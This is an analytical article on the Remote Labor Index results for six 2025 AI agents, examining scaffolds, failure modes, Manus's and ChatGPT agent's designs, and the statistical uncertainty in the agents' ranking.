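
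The Remote Labor Index study attributes the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model's failure in the desktop scaffold to Google having tuned it for browser-only environments. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) also describes it as optimized mainly for web browsers and not yet for controlling a desktop operating system. It therefore had little preparation for a 3D modeling program, and its failure is a poor guide to how Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done with better computer-use training.

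### Did the first runs understate the models?

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham argued that the setups used in the first RLI runs had probably kept the models from performing as well as they could. They cited the one-hour limit, which they say applied to both of the researchers' own scaffolds, and how little relevant software was preinstalled.

Brand and Burnham also thought that neither scaffold suited the work very well. The projects often call for files from professional design programs, but Photoshop and the 3D program Fusion 360 don't run on the study's Linux desktop. A model had to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD, which Brand and Burnham consider less capable. In OpenHands, the supplied generators encouraged models to produce a video with Veo when a carefully built animation might have served the client better.

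The researchers told Brand and Burnham that they had since significantly upgraded their scaffolds, adding more preinstalled software and a much longer time limit. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, a newer Anthropic model, with the upgraded scaffolds, and it still scored only about 4%.

That result is good evidence that poor setups were not the main reason for the low scores of 2025. But it doesn't show how much the original setups lowered each agent's score, and one or two extra successes would be enough to change the ranking. The researchers would have to rerun the 2025 models in the upgraded scaffolds to measure the effect. The Center for AI Safety reported in July 2026 that they have since given newer models much more extensive setups, with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications installed.

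These criticisms apply only to the scaffolds that the researchers ran themselves, not to Manus and ChatGPT agent, which used their makers' own software and time limits. This matters for the ranking because if the first runs did understate some agents' performance, the effect was probably larger for Grok 4, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the two products.

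## Which projects the agents completed and how the rest failed

Most of the 25 successes were creative projects, especially ones involving sound or images. Mazeika and colleagues report that agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a song's vocals from its accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. Agents also produced advertisements and logos, wrote reports, retrieved data from the web and coded interactive charts.

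In most of these jobs, one existing tool or one well-developed skill is enough for nearly all of the work. For example, free programs can split a song into vocals and accompaniment, so an agent that can type commands only has to find one, run it and save the results. Mazeika and colleagues observe that many successes came on projects whose main difficulty was processing text or creating images, which models were already fairly good at.

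But the agents failed at most of the audio work too. In Mazeika and colleagues' breakdown, audio made up about 10% of the RLI, or 24 projects, not counting music composition, so the six agents made about 144 attempts at audio projects. At least two of the 25 successes were in other fields, so at most 23 of those attempts, or 16%, succeeded. The true share was lower, because the 25 also included logos and reports.

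The length of a job seems to matter less than its type. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long professionals had taken to complete them, and found that newer models did no worse on the long ones. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. The 2025 agents had too few successes to make the same comparison useful.

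### Manus's Halloween advertisements

Mazeika and colleagues identify the agent behind only two successful projects. One is Manus's work for a client who wanted two playful Halloween advertisements for Facebook. The ads had to include the client's recipe photos, the phrases "Spooktacular sale" and "20% off site wide", and the coupon code SPOOKY20.

An image generator can do almost all of this job by turning the photos and a description into a finished picture. The client had already written the text, which was short enough that a generator had a fair chance of spelling it correctly and anyone could check it at a glance. The job required no animation or other views of the dishes. It would have been harder if the client had needed an editable design file with separate layers.

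Manus used its built-in tools, but Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an image generator in their scaffold. Those three could have made similar advertisements, but the study doesn't report whether evaluators accepted any from them.

### Sonnet 4.5's interactive map

The other named success is a data visualization by Sonnet 4.5 that runs in a web browser. In the paper's example, the input is an Excel table and the result is a world map with charts. This is probably the World Happiness dashboard, since that project's brief matches.

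The client wanted a map that shades each country by its happiness score and shows the country's name and exact score when a visitor points to it or clicks on it. Selecting a country also had to highlight it in a second chart, to help visitors explore why some countries score higher than others. The result had to be a self-contained package of web files.

A model can do all of this by writing code. The data come from one spreadsheet, free software libraries can draw the map and charts, and a short formula turns each score into a color. Mazeika and colleagues think 2025 agents can easily make simple web visualizations, but point out that such projects are a small part of remote work.

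Even so, such a dashboard is easy to get wrong. The Washington Post (2026) examined AI versions of the World Happiness project and found missing data for some countries, overlapping text, and legends with the wrong colors or none. When a country's name is spelled differently in the spreadsheet and the map file, the code often leaves that country blank without raising an error.

The Post doesn't say which agents made these mistakes. Assuming this is the same dashboard project that Sonnet 4.5 completed, either evaluators accepted its version despite visible mistakes, or the mistakes came only from the other five agents, at least some of which failed the project.

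### What was wrong with the rejected work

To find out why deliverables failed, the researchers sorted the problems described in the written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations into four categories. They assigned each deliverable to one or more of these categories.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
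| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An eight-second video instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between 3D views |

Poor-quality work includes robotic voice-overs and browser games that run but look amateurish. Unusable files include work in the wrong format, such as a logo made of pixels for a client who needs vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size.

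The four shares add up to 113.7%, so if every deliverable had at least one problem, at most 13.7% fell into more than one category. That overlap is surprisingly small for work this bad, probably because evaluators had instructions to stop once they found a flaw that made the work unusable. They also couldn't judge the animation in a video that wouldn't open. Poor quality therefore probably affected more than 45.6% of deliverables, since missing or broken files would have hidden some of it.

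Some failures don't fit the categories well. The Post describes a browser game that was playable and not obviously incomplete, but the agent had ignored the client's instruction to give it a brewing theme.

### The tree-care video and the earbuds

The study also names the agents behind two failures. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to make an animated film, about 60 seconds long, on trimming, pruning, stump removal and tree health. The client wanted flat 2D graphics with bold lettering, icons, some character movement and smooth transitions. The only input was a recorded voice-over.

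Gemini 2.5 Pro had two obvious ways to make the film. It could use Veo 3, the video generator in its scaffold, but Veo's clips were only about eight seconds long at the time, so it would have needed at least eight in the same style, cut to fit the narration. Or it could write code to draw and animate the graphics, which gives exact control over lettering and timing but easily ends up as plain shapes sliding around. The Remote Labor Index paper includes frames from the rejected video but doesn't explain which method Gemini 2.5 Pro used or why evaluators rejected the video.

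The other named failure is GPT-5's attempt at the earbud animations, a job that took the professional 60 hours, according to Brand and Burnham. The Post reports that no agent produced acceptable work, and compares three of the attempts. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 made poor 3D models. Manus made no 3D model, and its earbuds changed appearance from clip to clip, as tends to happen when a generator draws each clip from scratch.

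Manus ranked first overall, but on this project it left out the 3D models the client had ordered, which GPT-5 at least attempted. All three attempts count equally as failures in the automation rate.

Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that agents sometimes fail because they don't use the tools a professional would. A designer would build the earbuds in 3D software with a visual interface, while a chatbot usually tries to make them by writing code, because its training concentrated on text and programming. This explanation fits the two named failures and Sonnet 4.5's success, since a dashboard is one of the few visual products that professionals also make by writing code.

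### Whether agents could have caught their mistakes

Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check and correct their work. They see this most in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking, listening and trying things out. To fix a fault in a game, for example, an agent has to play it, notice when something looks or behaves wrong, and work out which part of the code is responsible.

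A floor plan in the Post's article shows how hard it can be for an agent to find its own errors. The client wanted a digital version of a hand-drawn sketch. The best AI version looked plausible but was completely wrong. The agent couldn't have noticed this without comparing each wall and door with the sketch.

This explanation works well for inconsistent images and bad floor plans, but less well for missing and broken files. An agent can check whether a file is empty or how long a video lasts with a single command. Either the agents didn't run such checks, or they found the problem and submitted the work anyway because they couldn't do better. Evaluators saw only the finished files, so their justifications can't show which happened. Scale AI's computer-use scaffold recorded every action, and those records could help answer this for Sonnet 4.5, but the study reports no such analysis.

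The Center for AI Safety found in 2026 that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examined it critically. The Center got better results when a separate critic agent opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, and the original agent then revised it. It doesn't report how large the improvement was. Telling an agent to check its own work is not enough. Sonnet 4.5 was told to inspect its files by screenshot, and evaluators still rejected 235 of its 240 deliverables.

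Jason Hausenloy, one of the RLI researchers, told the Post that the failures more broadly reflect agents' lack of long-term memory and their weakness at visual tasks, such as imagining how an object would look if rotated. The visual weakness clearly matters for the earbuds. The lack of memory is a less convincing explanation, because each project was a separate job with no earlier feedback to remember. It may still be part of the difference between an agent and a freelancer who has learned from many earlier jobs.

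### Why the missing list of projects matters

All of this helps explain why the scores were low, but not why Manus came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last. Mazeika and colleagues don't publish which projects each agent completed or how its other attempts failed, and both would be needed to explain the ranking.

The public materials don't supply the missing information. The Center for AI Safety's *The RLI public set* includes the briefs, input files and professionals' work for the ten released projects, but no AI deliverables or scores. The overview page of the project website gives the same six rates as Mazeika and colleagues' paper. Rerunning the agents on the ten public projects would not help much either, because an agent with a 2.5% success rate would complete an average of 0.25 of them.

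Very different results could have produced this order. If Grok 4 completed five easy projects and Manus completed the same five plus one more, the two agents would be almost identical. If Manus instead completed six image projects and Grok 4 completed five audio projects, they would have quite different strengths, and Manus would be ahead partly because of the mix of projects in the test. With a few more audio projects and a few fewer design projects, Grok 4 might have come first. The overlap between their completed projects also affects the statistical test for a difference between them.

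The agents do not seem to have all succeeded on the same few projects. The researchers mention eight kinds of successful work, from sound effects to data retrieval, but Manus completed only six projects. Unless some projects covered more than one kind, other agents must have completed at least two that Manus did not.

The study's estimate of cost savings also suggests that other agents completed projects Manus did not. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how much clients could save on the whole set by using AI wherever at least one agent had succeeded at a lower cost. The technology site Neurohive reads their chart as showing a saving of 4% by October 2025. Manus's six projects account for only 1.2% of the set's total price, so the saving could not have been more than 1.2% if the other agents had completed nothing beyond those six.

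If no two agents completed the same project, the projects completed by all six add up to 4.0% of the total price. That would mean little overlap, at least among the more expensive projects. But the 4% is rounded and read from a chart that may also include models outside the ranking, and cheap projects could overlap without changing it much.

A breakdown of failures by agent would also be useful, but the existing sample is small. If the 400 evaluations were spread evenly, each agent would have about 67, and two agents' rates of poor-quality work would have to differ by about 17 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A list of the completed projects, with only 25 entries, would be more informative. It would show whether Manus's lead came from image work, where its built-in tools might have helped, or from several kinds of project.

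## How Manus and ChatGPT agent work, and whether that explains their places

The makers of Manus and ChatGPT agent controlled almost everything about how their products worked, and they took nearly opposite approaches. Manus's maker wrote elaborate software around other companies' models, while OpenAI gave its own new model a small set of tools.

### How Manus works

A customer describes a job to Manus in ordinary language, and Manus works on it alone and returns finished files. Meta bought Butterfly Effect, the company that owns Manus, for more than US$2 billion, but the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Butterfly Effect's founders and investors bought the company back in 2026, according to Stenlund's *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* (2026). AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that the company then raised more than US$500 million in October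 from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent.

Yichao Ji, Manus's co-founder and chief scientist, explained its design in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), published in July 2025, a few weeks after the researchers generated most of the Manus deliverables. He writes that his team had to choose between training its own agent model and building on existing ones. At his previous company he had trained language models from scratch, and GPT-3 made them irrelevant overnight. This time the team used existing models and concentrated on "context engineering", which means deciding what information a model sees at each step and in what form. That let the team release improvements in hours instead of weeks, and a better model from another company would improve Manus too.

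Manus uses the same basic loop as OpenHands, the scaffold that ran Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model picks an action, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) carries it out, and the software adds the action and its result to the context, the text the model reads before picking the next one. An average task takes about 50 of these actions.

The loop therefore can't explain why Manus finished ahead of those three models. If Manus's scaffold helped, it was probably because of how it handles the problems that build up over dozens of steps.

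### What the design choices are for

Cost is one of those problems. The model rereads the entire context at every step, and the context keeps growing, while each reply is usually a short command. Ji reports that Manus's models read about 100 tokens for every token they write.

Suppose that each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The total amount that the model reads is then

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens.

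This would cost about $3.83 at the price Ji gives for Claude Sonnet, $3 per million tokens. But a provider can store the results of earlier computation in a KV-cache and charge only $0.30 per million for tokens the model has already processed. If only the 50,000 new tokens are charged at the full price, the total falls to about $0.52.

The saving depends on the beginning of the context staying exactly the same. Changing one token makes the cache useless from that point on, so Ji advises adding new material at the end and leaving earlier entries unchanged. He also warns against putting the time, to the second, at the top of an agent's instructions, because it would change at every step. Cheaper steps don't improve the work by themselves, but they let a company offer longer runs for the same subscription fee.

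Memory is a harder problem because a long web page or PDF can fill much of a model's context, and models tend to perform worse on very long contexts even when everything fits. Deleting old material is risky because a detail from step 5 might matter at step 40. Manus has the model write notes and results to files in its virtual machine and reread them when needed. The software can also drop a web page's text from the context as long as it keeps the address, so that the model can reopen the page.

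On a long task, a model can also lose track of its goal. To prevent this, Manus writes a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as it works, ticking off what it has finished. For the Halloween advertisements, the list might include using the client's photos, adding the coupon code and packing both ads into a zip file. Each rewrite puts the remaining goals at the end of the context, where the model is less likely to overlook them than in the middle of a long log.

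Manus also keeps failed commands and their error messages in the model's context, so the model tends to try something else. Ji's team found that deleting a failed attempt makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

A model with too many tools picks the wrong one more often, so Ji's team tried showing it only the tools it needed at the moment. This caused two problems. Tool descriptions sit near the start of the context, so changing them invalidates the cache for everything that follows. The model also gets confused when its earlier actions refer to tools that are no longer listed.

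The Manus team decided to mask tools instead of removing them. A language model scores every possible next token and chooses among the high-scoring ones. Manus's software leaves all the tool descriptions in place but blocks the tokens that would start a forbidden action. Browser tools all have names that begin with "browser", and command-line tools have names that begin with "shell", so the software can restrict the model to one group by controlling only the first part of the name.

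Finally, Ji says that when Manus does repetitive work, such as reviewing 20 résumés, it can start handling each item like the last, even when that no longer makes sense. The software counters this by slightly varying the wording and format of the records that the model reads.

These solutions are sensible, but Ji gives no measurements of how much any of them improves the finished work. He describes the team's method as trial and error, says they rebuilt the framework four times, and presents the results as patterns that worked for them. In March 2025 Ji said that Manus divided work among a planner, a knowledge agent and an executor, as The Decoder reported in *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). His July article doesn't mention this division, so it is unclear whether the June version still had it.

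Most of these techniques help an agent stay organized, which is only part of what the Remote Labor Index requires. A to-do list could reduce incomplete work, but it would help less with poor quality, the most common problem, because an agent can tick off "model the charging case" even when the case looks wrong. The list didn't prevent every omission either, since Manus handed in its earbud videos without the 3D models the client had ordered.

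### Which models Manus used

Butterfly Effect did not train a large model of its own for Manus. In March 2025 Ji confirmed to users that Manus ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and on several versions of Qwen that his team had trained further. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One user had found that Manus gave Claude access to 29 tools and relied on Browser Use, a free program that lets models operate websites. Ji added that the team was testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

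On 28 March the company announced that it was bringing Claude 3.7 to Manus's tasks, AiNews reported in *Manus Adds Mobile App, Claude 3.7, and Subscription Plans in Beta*. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May, it cited praise from companies including Manus, which commended the model for following complex instructions, reasoning clearly and producing attractive work. Manus's developers had therefore tried Sonnet 4 before the researchers generated most of the deliverables in June.

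Manus's developers may not have put every model they tried into the product. Ji's July article uses Claude Sonnet's prices as an example without giving a version number, and Mazeika and colleagues don't identify the models inside Manus, so it is unknown which model did the June work. The best guess is Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps with tuned Qwen models for some steps. The September deliverables could have come from a different combination.

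### How ChatGPT agent works

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 as a merger of two earlier products. Operator could click, scroll and type on websites but was poor at long analysis, while deep research could read many sources and write a report but couldn't operate an interactive site. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025), the company describes the tools it gave the combined product:

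- a visual browser, in which the model sees pages as a person would and uses a mouse and keyboard;
- a text browser for faster reading and searching;
- a terminal, where the model can run code and create files;
- direct access to the programming interfaces of online services;
- connectors, which let it read from a customer's accounts, such as Gmail or GitHub.

All of these tools share one virtual computer, so files and progress carry over between them. The model can download a spreadsheet in the browser, change it with a terminal command, and open the result in the visual browser to see how it looks. For the World Happiness dashboard, it could write the code and then click on the map to test it. The connectors would have helped little in the Remote Labor Index, because each brief came with its own input files and there was no client account to search.

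The model itself was new. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) places it in the same family as o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released earlier in 2025. The launch announcement says that the model chooses its own tools but does not explain how it learned to. The Day After AI, in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent to Automate Online Tasks and Enhance Productivity*, attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the choices that lead to success. The claim is brief and comes from a secondary source, but it is plausible because The Decoder describes OpenAI training Operator for web tasks in the same way.

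OpenAI gives more detail about training the model to be careful. The model learned to ask for confirmation before actions with real consequences, such as buying something or sending an email, and did so in 91% of test cases. It also learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. This training probably had little effect on projects that involved no purchases or emails, and the researchers had told the agent not to ask questions.

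Another safety measure could have mattered more. At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's internet access to downloading images and certain datasets. A model in OpenHands could install extra software when a project needed it, and the researchers told it to install whatever the media generators required. ChatGPT agent may have been limited to the programs already on its virtual computer, which would be a serious handicap for a job like separating the vocals from a song. OpenAI said it might relax the restriction later, and Mazeika and colleagues don't give the dates of their ChatGPT agent runs, so it's unclear whether the restriction still applied.

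ChatGPT agent was also designed for a different kind of work. OpenAI said it had focused first on documents and slides made of text, charts, images and simple shapes, and warned that new slideshows could look rudimentary. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing real spreadsheets, the agent scored 45.5%, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people. On an internal OpenAI test of professional tasks, experts judged its work as good as or better than a person's about half the time.

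That last result is far from 1.3%. OpenAI's examples from its test include a competitive analysis of urgent care providers and a detailed loan repayment schedule, which are mostly research and calculation. The Remote Labor Index has many more videos, 3D models and drawings, and excludes most writing. ChatGPT agent's fifth place may therefore reflect this mix of projects more than its usefulness in an office.

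### Whether the agent products did better

The best evidence that Manus's scaffold and tools helped is that it finished first with older models. Most of its work dates from June 2025, so the models it used then must have been older than ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. Newer models usually do better on the Remote Labor Index, so Manus was probably getting more out of the models it used.

Manus completed six projects and Sonnet 4.5 completed five, even though Manus was probably running an earlier Claude model and Sonnet 4.5 had a full virtual desktop and extra instructions for checking its work. If a Claude model that was six months or a year old could do as well inside Manus as the newest one did outside it, Manus's software helped about as much as the improvement in the model.

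That argument has two weak points. Some of the Manus work dates from September, and the study doesn't report whether that work includes any of the six successes. Manus's lead over Sonnet 4.5 is a single project, so the argument is much stronger support for Manus being about as good than for it being better.

ChatGPT agent is the main evidence against products having a general advantage over plain models. It completed three projects and finished behind three plain models, although its work came third in the separate head-to-head comparisons. The closest comparison is with GPT-5, a plain model from the same company, which completed four projects. But GPT-5 was also newer, so comparing the two can't show whether OpenAI's product improved or worsened the results.

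Averages don't help much either:

agent products: (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5 projects

plain models: (5 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 4.0 projects

Manus and ChatGPT agent completed an average of 4.5 projects, half a project more than the plain models. If Manus had completed one project fewer, the averages would be equal. If the ranking had used GPT-5's weaker run, on the virtual desktop, the plain models' average would drop from 4 to 3.5 and the gap would double to one project. Manus and ChatGPT agent were three projects apart, six times the gap between the two averages.

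If being a product made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 47% of the time. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six agents, 7 do at least as well as the actual products, averaging 4.5 projects or more.

The results don't support the claim that agent products did better as a group. They are compatible with a real advantage for Manus, and the age of its models makes that more likely than its small lead alone would suggest. An advantage common to all agent products would be surprising, because Manus and ChatGPT agent had different models, tools and restrictions, even though they shared a business model.

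### Which causes the results can separate

At least five differences could explain where the two products finished. The table compares them with the plain models on each one.

| Possible cause | Manus | ChatGPT agent | Plain models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Sonnet 4, perhaps with tuned Qwen models | OpenAI model from the o3 family | Grok 4, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
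| Media tools | Image and video generators | No generators in OpenAI's list of tools | Image, speech and video generators in OpenHands; apparently none for Sonnet 4.5 |
| Time allowed | Unknown; about 50 tool calls in an average task | From 5 minutes to over an hour | One hour by default |
| Planning and memory | To-do list and files | One virtual computer for all tools | Log of past steps in OpenHands; very long context for Sonnet 4.5 |
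| Self-checking | Errors stay in the context | Can view its own output in a browser | Explicit instructions for Sonnet 4.5 only |

The study isolates only one cause, the underlying model, and only among the three plain models that ran in OpenHands. The study has no such comparison for Manus or ChatGPT agent, because the researchers did not run either product's model outside that product.

Media tools might explain Manus's lead, since many of the successful projects involved images or sound. Bloomberg reported in *AI Upstart Manus Starts Text-to-Video Service to Take On OpenAI* (2025) that Manus added video generation at the beginning of June 2025, with early access for paying customers. Fla's *Manus adds Veo3 model for enhanced video generation* says that paying customers also got Google's Veo 3. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether they used a paid Manus account, but if they did, some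 or all of the June runs would have had these features.

But the three models in OpenHands had media generators too, including Veo 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came last, while Sonnet 4.5 tied for second apparently without any, so generators alone didn't determine the order. Manus might have used its generators better. ETCentric's *Manus AI Takes an Agentic Approach with Its Video Generator* reports that Manus's maker presented image generation as one step in a larger plan. That was a marketing claim, though, and the changing earbuds in Manus's clips are a reason to doubt that it always worked.

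For ChatGPT agent, missing media tools are a more convincing explanation. OpenAI's announcement lists no generator for images, video or speech. The projects that agents completed included advertisements and logos, and an agent without an image generator would have to find pictures online or draw them with code. One more success would have put ChatGPT agent level with GPT-5, and two would have tied it for second. The researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the projects that ChatGPT agent failed and other agents completed were mostly image work.

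The effect of time is harder to judge. OpenAI's Yash Kumar and Isa Fulford said that ChatGPT agent's tasks took from five minutes to more than an hour, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI engineers demo ChatGPT Agent handling multi-step tasks* (2025). The Day After AI puts most of them at 5 to 30 minutes. ChatGPT agent could therefore run at least as long as the plain models, so a shortage of time probably doesn't explain its fifth place. For Manus, Ji gives the number of steps but not the minutes. Manus had a standard mode and a high-performance mode, and the study doesn't report which the researchers chose. If they used the slower, more thorough mode, extra computing time could account for a lead of one project.

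Planning and memory are the most distinctive parts of Manus's design, but we can't tell from the results whether they mattered. Manus was the only agent with this combination of a to-do list, outside memory and masked tools, and it also had its own models and time limits. Any of these could have produced the sixth success. Logs of the runs would help a little, since they might show, for example, that Manus often went back to its list and found a missing file before handing in its work.

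Self-checking has the same problem. Manus keeps errors in its context, which helps when a command fails with a message, but a badly shaped earbud produces no error message. Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to inspect its work, but it also had a different scaffold and a longer context, so the results can't isolate the effect of the instructions either. ChatGPT agent could look at its output in a browser, but it is unknown whether it regularly did so.

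With six scores and at least five possible causes, many explanations fit the ranking equally well. Testing more agents would help distinguish between them only if some of the agents differed in just one respect.

### An experiment that would settle it

The study did not compare the same model inside and outside an agent product. To test Manus this way, the researchers could run one version of Claude Sonnet on all 240 projects twice, once inside Manus and once in OpenHands. Both setups would need the same media generators, preinstalled programs, time limit and budget, and evaluators would judge the work without knowing which setup had produced it. Any consistent difference in the scores would then come from Manus's own software.

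A single pair of runs would not be enough, because an agent can succeed at a project one day and fail it the next. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. If the two setups complete m₁ and m₂ projects on average, a cautious estimate of the runs needed for each is

n ≈ 7.84 × (m₁ + m₂) / (m₁ − m₂)².

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each setup would need about 8 runs to confirm a difference between six projects and three, and about 86 runs to confirm a difference between six and five, which is Manus's lead over Sonnet 4.5. Each would need fewer runs if agents tended to complete the same projects every time.

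Generating the work would cost only about $560 per run if each deliverable cost the study's average of $2.34. Judging it would be the main expense. Two evaluators would each spend 11.4 minutes on every deliverable, so judging would take about 91 hours for one run and about 1,460 hours for 8 runs of each setup. The researchers could cut that time by more than half by using only the 99 or so projects that Claude Fable 5.2 has since completed, because a 2025 model would rarely succeed at the others. They should not choose the projects that Manus completed in 2025, because some of those successes were partly luck and the selection would favor Manus.

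If Manus won, the researchers could run a second round to find out why. Ji describes his techniques clearly enough for other developers to build them into OpenHands. The researchers could add the to-do list to one version, the file memory to another and both to a third, then compare each with the plain scaffold. They could test a separate self-checking step in the same way. These tests would also show whether the techniques work outside Manus.

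To separate the effect of ChatGPT agent's model from that of its tools and restrictions, OpenAI would have to make the model available outside the product or put GPT-5 inside it. Testing GPT-5 inside the product would be especially informative because GPT-5 already has a score in OpenHands. If GPT-5 did worse in ChatGPT agent than in OpenHands, the product's tools and restrictions would be the likely cause. If it did equally well, the product's older model would be the better explanation for fifth place.

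Outsiders could not do all of this alone. Butterfly Effect would have to keep the same model in Manus throughout the experiment and record how much computing each project used. OpenAI would have to do the same for ChatGPT agent, which has changed since 2025. The AI Agent Index's entry on *ChatGPT Agent* lists GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 among the available models and notes that OpenAI retires older ones. Scale AI has also tested Manus 1.5 and 1.6, but a new version can change both the model and the scaffold. To repeat the October 2025 comparison exactly, both companies would have to restore old versions of their products, so a new experiment with current models is more realistic. It would also need fewer runs to detect the same relative improvement, because current models complete far more projects.

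## What a difference of one project means

If the evaluators' verdicts were right, Manus completed six projects and Grok 4 completed five. That difference doesn't establish that Manus is the better agent, because either agent might have scored differently on a second attempt or on another 240 projects.

In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is what someone choosing an agent for a new job needs to know.

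The published results include little information about either kind of uncertainty. Scale AI states on its leaderboard that the automation rate has no confidence interval, and Mazeika and colleagues give none in their paper, although they calculate intervals for the Elo scores. They also report no repeated runs. GPT-5's two runs used different scaffolds, so they don't show how much a score varies between runs with the same setup. Still, the six counts and the number of projects are enough for a basic calculation.

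### How uncertain each rate is

The usual starting point is to treat the projects as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar ones, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for AI tests in general. Manus then has some true success rate p on that collection, and the study provides an estimate of it. The probability of exactly k successes in 240 projects is

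P(X = k) = C(240, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(240 − k),

where C(240, k) is the number of ways to choose k projects out of 240.

A 95% confidence interval contains the success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The exact method, also called the Clopper-Pearson method, finds the two ends separately. For Manus, the lower end is 0.9%, the rate at which six or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 5.4%, the rate at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If researchers repeated the study many times with new projects, at least 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

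| Agent | Projects completed | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 0.9% to 5.4% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.7% to 4.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.7% to 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.5% to 4.2% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 0.1% to 3.0% |

These intervals are wide compared with the gaps between the agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval includes 2.5%, the rate that put Manus first. All six agents could have the same true rate, such as 2%, and every row of the table would be consistent with it.

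Miller suggests a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve. This works well for a large test with scores near the middle of the range, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro it gives −0.3% to 2.0%, and a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

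The problem is worse when the rate is near zero. If an agent's true rate were 0.83%, the simple interval from a 240-project test would contain that rate only about 86% of the time. Most misses would come from runs in which the agent completed no projects, because the standard error is then zero and the interval contains only 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues find that the exact method gives wider intervals than necessary. They prefer the Wilson method, which gives 1.2% to 5.3% for Manus and 0.2% to 3.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice between these two methods makes little difference to the ranking.

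All of these calculations assume that the projects are independent. If one freelancer supplied two similar logo jobs, an agent that could do one could probably do the other, so the pair would provide less information than two unrelated jobs. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a large effect of this kind when testing a model on sets of 100 math problems. The score varied from set to set with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10.

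The effect is probably much smaller in the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers supplied an average of only about 1.5 projects each before the researchers discarded any. If m is the average number of projects per source and ρ is the correlation between projects from the same source, the usual correction widens an interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Even a correlation of 0.5 would widen the intervals by only about 13%. But the intervals can't correct for the fact that freelancers and researchers chose the projects instead of sampling freelance work at random.

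### Comparing first place with last

Two agents whose intervals overlap may still differ in ability. Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the same true rate only if the study's estimate was too high for Manus, too low for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or both, and two large errors in opposite directions are less likely than one.

The intervals also don't account for all the agents attempting the same projects. An unusually easy set would raise every score, and much of that shared effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Suppose one agent completed 60 projects and another completed 50 of those 60 and no others. Their separate intervals would overlap widely, yet the first agent would have completed all ten projects on which they differed. If two agents were equally good and differed on ten projects, one of them would complete all ten only 0.2% of the time.

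McNemar's test uses this pairing. It sets aside every project on which both agents succeeded or both failed, since those show nothing about which is better, and looks only at projects that exactly one of them completed. If the agents are equally good, each of these projects is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number that only Manus completed and c the number that only Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. The exact p-value is

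p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, min(b, c))] / 2^(b + c),

with a maximum of 1. It is the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good agents, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

Without a list of each agent's completed projects, b and c are unknown. But Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only two, which leaves three possibilities.

| Completed by both | Only Manus | Only Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exact p | Mid-p |
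|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.289 | 0.180 |

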